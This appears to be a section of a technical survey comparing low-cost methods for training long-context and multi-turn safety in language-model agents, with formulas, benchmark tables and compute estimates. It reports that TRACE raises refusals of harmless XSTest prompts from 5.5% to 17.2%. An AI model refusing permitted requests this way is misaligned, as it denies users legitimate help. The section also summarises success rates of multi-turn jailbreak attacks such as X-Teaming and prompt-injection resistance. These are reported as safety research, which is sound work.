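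If a model handles a short input well and a long one badly, its own short-input response can serve as the training target for the long input. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongPO*, used this for questions about documents. The model writes an instruction about one chunk of a long document and responds to it twice, once from the chunk and once from the whole document. The response based on the chunk becomes the preferred one and the other becomes the rejected one. Training then uses the whole document as input:

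score(y) = β · log [π(y | long input) / π_ref(y | short input)]

loss = −log σ(score(preferred) − score(rejected))

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under the frozen copy, β is a constant, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The only change from ordinary DPO is that the frozen copy receives the chunk instead of the whole document. This keeps the model close to its behaviour on short inputs.

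With the change, Mistral-7B's score on ∞Bench, a test with inputs of over 100,000 tokens, rose from 13.8 to 39.3, compared with 25.6 for ordinary DPO on the same data. Its score on MMLU, a knowledge test with short questions, stayed about the same.

LongPO saves human annotation but little compute. The model still trains on full documents, and only the frozen copy processes shorter text. With 131,072-token documents and 32,768-token chunks, this removes about a fifth of DPO's computation for Llama 8B. Chen and colleagues used 45,000 samples of up to 128,000 tokens in their first round. Training a model of that size on those samples would take up to about 1,000 H100-hours, or $4,500 at Nebius's price.

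*SoLoPO* (2025) removes more of the long-sequence work by splitting the loss in two:

loss = preference loss on the short input + α · penalty(|β · log π(y | short input) − β · log π(y | long input)|)

The first part of the loss is ordinary preference training on short inputs. The second part, weighted by α, penalises the model for giving the preferred response y a different probability after the long input than after the short one. The model never has to process the rejected response with the long input, and the frozen copy never has to process the long input at all.

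DPO takes eight of the units used earlier on a long pair, while SoLoPO takes three plus the work on the short pair. At the average lengths in the team's training data (7,500 tokens for long pairs and 1,100 for short ones), SoLoPO needs about half as much work. Measured running time fell by 52% at 9,000 tokens, and the longest sequence that fit in memory was 2.1 times as long. For ORPO, a preference method with no frozen copy, the saving was 26%. A trainer that already shares one history between the two responses needs only about four units for DPO, so it would gain much less from SoLoPO.

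Qwen2.5-7B did better on long-context question-answering tests when trained this way than when trained with ordinary preference training on long pairs, and it kept its ability on short tasks.

Neither method has been tested on safety, and Chen and colleagues filtered out responses they call "censored", which probably means refusals. Both methods would suit a model that refuses a harmful request when it appears alone but complies when it follows 100,000 tokens of unrelated text. They could also help when a model stops following a rule given earlier in a conversation. The short input would then contain the rule and the current request, and the long input would contain the whole conversation.

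But both methods assume the short input contains everything relevant. If an email is a breach only because of what the agent read 20 steps earlier, and the short version leaves that out, training would teach the model to ignore the evidence of harm. So someone has to identify the relevant steps first, which is difficult in a long agent run.

### Training at moderate length

A developer can also leave the objective unchanged, run RL on inputs of moderate length, and rely on the model to generalize to longer ones. In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained on inputs of about 16,000 tokens because they considered RL at 128,000 prohibitively expensive. For Llama 8B, processing 131,072 tokens takes about 20 times as much computation as processing 16,384, and eight times as much memory for the KV cache.

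Their hardest training tasks hide a question in a collection of documents. The model has to follow a chain of random keys, each pointing to the next, until it reaches the real question, and then answer it from the documents. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 16 A100 GPUs for 328 steps. These are its scores before and after:

| Test | Input length (tokens) | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
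| NarrativeQA | Up to 16,000 | 55.7 → 69.8 |
| NarrativeQA | 16,000 to 32,000 | 35.2 → 47.4 |
| NarrativeQA | 32,000 to 64,000 | 42.4 → 57.2 |
| RULER | 16,000 | 92.3 → 93.4 |
| RULER | 64,000 | 81.8 → 86.2 |
| RULER | 128,000 | 69.4 → 76.8 |

On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the gain was as large on inputs up to four times the training length as on inputs within it. On RULER, the score still improved at eight times the training length, though it remained well below the score at 16,000 tokens. The model could already read 128,000 tokens before this training, so the results show that a new way of working learned on short inputs extends to long ones, but not that training on short inputs creates the ability to read long ones.

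In *QwenLong-L1*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025) increased the input length in stages. After SFT on inputs of up to 20,000 tokens, they ran RL at up to 20,000 tokens and then at up to 60,000, carrying over the hardest examples. Going straight to the full range made training less stable and lowered scores, although the difference was smaller when SFT came first. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on 32 A100s raised its average score on seven tests by 5.1 points.

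Those tests allowed inputs of up to 120,000 tokens, but their average lengths ranged from about 5,000 to 30,000, so they provide little evidence about performance beyond the training length. Wang and colleagues got better evidence by running the same 32-billion-parameter model on RULER. It scored 70.2 at 128,000 tokens, twice its training length, compared with 40.9 for the model it started from. At 16,000 tokens, it scored slightly lower than the starting model.

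Starting with short inputs also worked better in an experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model. RL reached 68.2 after SFT on short inputs and 67.4 after SFT on long inputs, even though the long SFT had given the better starting point. However, the run with long SFT also skipped the staged RL, which may explain part of the difference.

Both teams trained on single questions with checkable answers, and neither tested safety. Their results make it plausible that an agent trained to find and apply a rule within 16,000 tokens would also do so within 64,000. They are much weaker evidence that it would still apply the rule after a hundred turns.

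### Changing what a short example teaches

Some methods need no long inputs. Anthropic's chat advice data and the tool descriptions it added to chat tasks both improved behaviour in agent scenarios. *TRACE*, published in October 2026, keeps the usual short pairs and changes how the model learns from each token. Its training set has only 400 examples.

For the safe response, the method compares two frozen models: the original, and a copy whose weights have been altered to remove its tendency to refuse. The difference in log-probability between the two, r, shows how closely each token is tied to refusing. The method then adds up these differences from each token to the end of the response:

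G(token j) = r(token j) + λ · G(token j + 1)

The constant λ is below 1, so later tokens count less in each token's sum. In "I cannot help," the word "cannot" has a large difference, and the sum for "I" includes part of it. Training gives more weight to tokens with high sums, so it reinforces the start of a refusal as well as its most obvious words.

For the rejected response, the method picks the ten tokens whose probability has risen most relative to the original model. It discourages each of these tokens and the most likely alternatives at that position, so that the model doesn't switch to another harmful wording. A penalty on large gradients limits damage to other abilities and replaces the harmless examples that most methods add.

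The team attacked the trained models with seven kinds of multi-turn conversation that work towards a harmful answer. These are the average percentages of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Original | Best of seven other methods | *TRACE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3 | 53.1 | 26.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 58.9 | 27.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4 | 49.9 | 27.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | – | 42.8 | 29.5 |
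| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1 | 54.7 | 34.4 |

The table omits the original Qwen-3.5-27B because its published scores are identical to Llama's on all seven attacks, which is almost certainly a copying error.

All the methods used the same 400 examples, so training on short pairs can improve multi-turn safety much more than ordinary DPO does. For Llama, the whole procedure took 3 hours on one H200, compared with 1.5 hours for DPO. Most of the extra time goes into the gradient penalty. Adding only the token weights to DPO took about two more minutes and lowered the success rate from 58.9% to 41.3%.

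The trained Llama model also refused 17.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 5.5%. A milder setting reduced this to 12.2% while keeping the attack success rate at 31.3%. One adaptive attack, X-Teaming, still succeeded 54% of the time on average across the five models.

*TRACE* also gives a mathematical condition for this kind of transfer. Let risk be the expected number of unsafe responses in a conversation. Then:

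risk ≤ [1 − ρ · (1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] · B + L

B is the risk that the original model would pose in the situations the trained model reaches. A fraction ρ of that risk occurs in situations with the same harmful intent as a training example. Δ measures how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens in those examples, and ε measures how much the risk differs between an example and its match. L is any increase in risk elsewhere. With ρ = 0.8, Δ = 3, ε = 0.5 and L = 0, the limit is 31% of B.

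Suppression on short examples lowers this limit only if Δ is greater than 2ε. Long histories could break that condition by making the situations less alike, and they could also lower ρ or raise L. The experiments used chat attacks without tools, so they don't show how the method performs after 30,000 tokens of agent history.

### Stopping at a refusal

If an agent refuses a task at turn 3 of a 40-turn episode, it learns little from the remaining turns. Agarwal and colleagues gave their agents a refusal tool, which provides a clear signal for ending the episode. Without one, the software may not detect a refusal. In the ToolEmu experiments described below, the software prompted an agent that had stopped acting up to five more times, even if the agent had stopped for safety reasons.

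Suppose half the tasks are harmful, the agent refuses 80% of those at turn 3, and all other episodes run for 40 turns. The average episode then lasts about 25 turns, 37% fewer than if every episode ran to the end. The reduction is larger if the judge rates early refusals above late ones, as it did in this training. In a synchronous system, though, the slots freed by early refusals stay empty until the slowest episode finishes.

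With early stopping, the agent also gets no practice in maintaining a refusal when the user argues or rephrases the request. And it saves no compute on harmless tasks or on harmful tasks that the agent carries out, including those with the late violations that are hardest to collect. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure how much compute early stopping saved.

### Training a safety specialist and distilling it

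A developer can also do the expensive safety training on a separate copy of the model, then transfer the result. NVIDIA did this for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, and Reflection combined specialists in a similar way for Beam. The main model, or student, generates an episode, and the specialist, or teacher, reads it and computes how probable it finds each token. The update uses the difference:

signal for a token = log-probability under the teacher − log-probability under the student

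Distillation gives every token its own signal, so it doesn't need a group of episodes to compare. NVIDIA generated one episode per prompt in this stage, compared with 16 in its RL stage, and found no benefit from generating more. By the earlier count, RL with 16 episodes takes at least 64 units of computation per prompt. If the teacher is the same size as the student, distillation takes about five units, or about a thirteenth as much: one to generate the episode, one for the teacher to read it and three for the update.

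The method also works when every episode in a group is safe, because the teacher can favour a more careful action even if no violation occurs. But the teacher can correct the student only in situations that the student reaches, and it must be able to assess long histories accurately. NVIDIA's safety teacher was trained on prompt-injection tasks that need only a short history, so its accuracy after 100,000 tokens is uncertain.

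Training the teacher still takes the usual amount of compute. The saving depends on reusing the teacher, as NVIDIA did when it used its first set of teachers again in a second round of distillation. A teacher from a different training pipeline may transfer poorly. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the student scored 33.0 without preparation and 44.4 after brief SFT on data like the teacher's, while the teacher scored 51.0.

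Across five agent tests, the student closed 67% to 173% of the gap to its teachers. NVIDIA doesn't report this figure for the safety teacher, so its results don't show how much of that teacher's resistance to prompt injections the final model kept.

### Whether safety training survives later training

Any of these savings could disappear if the next round of training undoes the safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, by Benjamin Plaut of UC Berkeley, tested whether safety training lasts through later helpfulness training, using ToolEmu, a set of 144 agent tasks with simulated tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that call for care. For example, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's medicine without saying by how much, and the agent should check instead of guessing.

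Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO and LoRA, first for safety and then for helpfulness, and compared them with models trained only for one or the other:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

A value of 0 means helpfulness training removed the entire safety gain, and 1 means it had no effect on the gain. The average was 0.84, with results between 0.64 and 1.05. When safety training came second, almost none of the helpfulness gain remained, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04 at the two strengths of training. Across all training runs, safer models were less helpful, even when Plaut trained for both goals at once.

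This contrasts with earlier findings that Plaut reviews. In chat models, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove safety training, and even harmless data can weaken it. Other researchers found that safety training also weakened in agents, including search agents trained only to be more helpful.

The results may not conflict, because the earlier work measured whether models comply with harmful requests, while Plaut mostly measured how carefully they carry out legitimate ones. Plaut also can't rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak. The runs ended at 8,000 tokens, so they didn't test whether safety in long contexts persists. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic did find that the benefits of their training documents survived later RL, which is some support from a larger developer.

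Testing whether safety persists through later training takes a lot of compute. Plaut's experiments took about 400 GPU-days, or 20 GPU-hours for each combination of settings, and full fine-tuning didn't fit in the available memory. Until there is better evidence, a developer should repeat the safety tests after each later training stage. If safety has declined, a three-hour run on short pairs is much easier to repeat than months of long episodes.

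| Option | Cost it removes | Evidence on safety |
|---|---|---|
| One decision on a stored history | Live environment and most generation, but not the long update | Better guardrail scores in *StepSafe*; capability tests only in *PivotRL* |
| LongPO | Human annotation, and about a fifth of DPO's computation | None |
| SoLoPO | About half of DPO's running time at 9,000 tokens | None |
| RL at moderate length, as in LoongRL and QwenLong-L1 | Up to about 95% of the computation per input, for 16,000 tokens instead of 128,000 | None |
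| *TRACE* | All long and multi-turn training data | Far fewer successful multi-turn chat attacks, but more refusals of harmless requests |
| Ending episodes at a refusal | All turns after the refusal | Safer behaviour in two of three small models, with no separate test of early stopping |
| Distilling a safety teacher | About 90% of the computation per prompt in the main model, but not the teacher's own training | No published figure for how much safety transfers |
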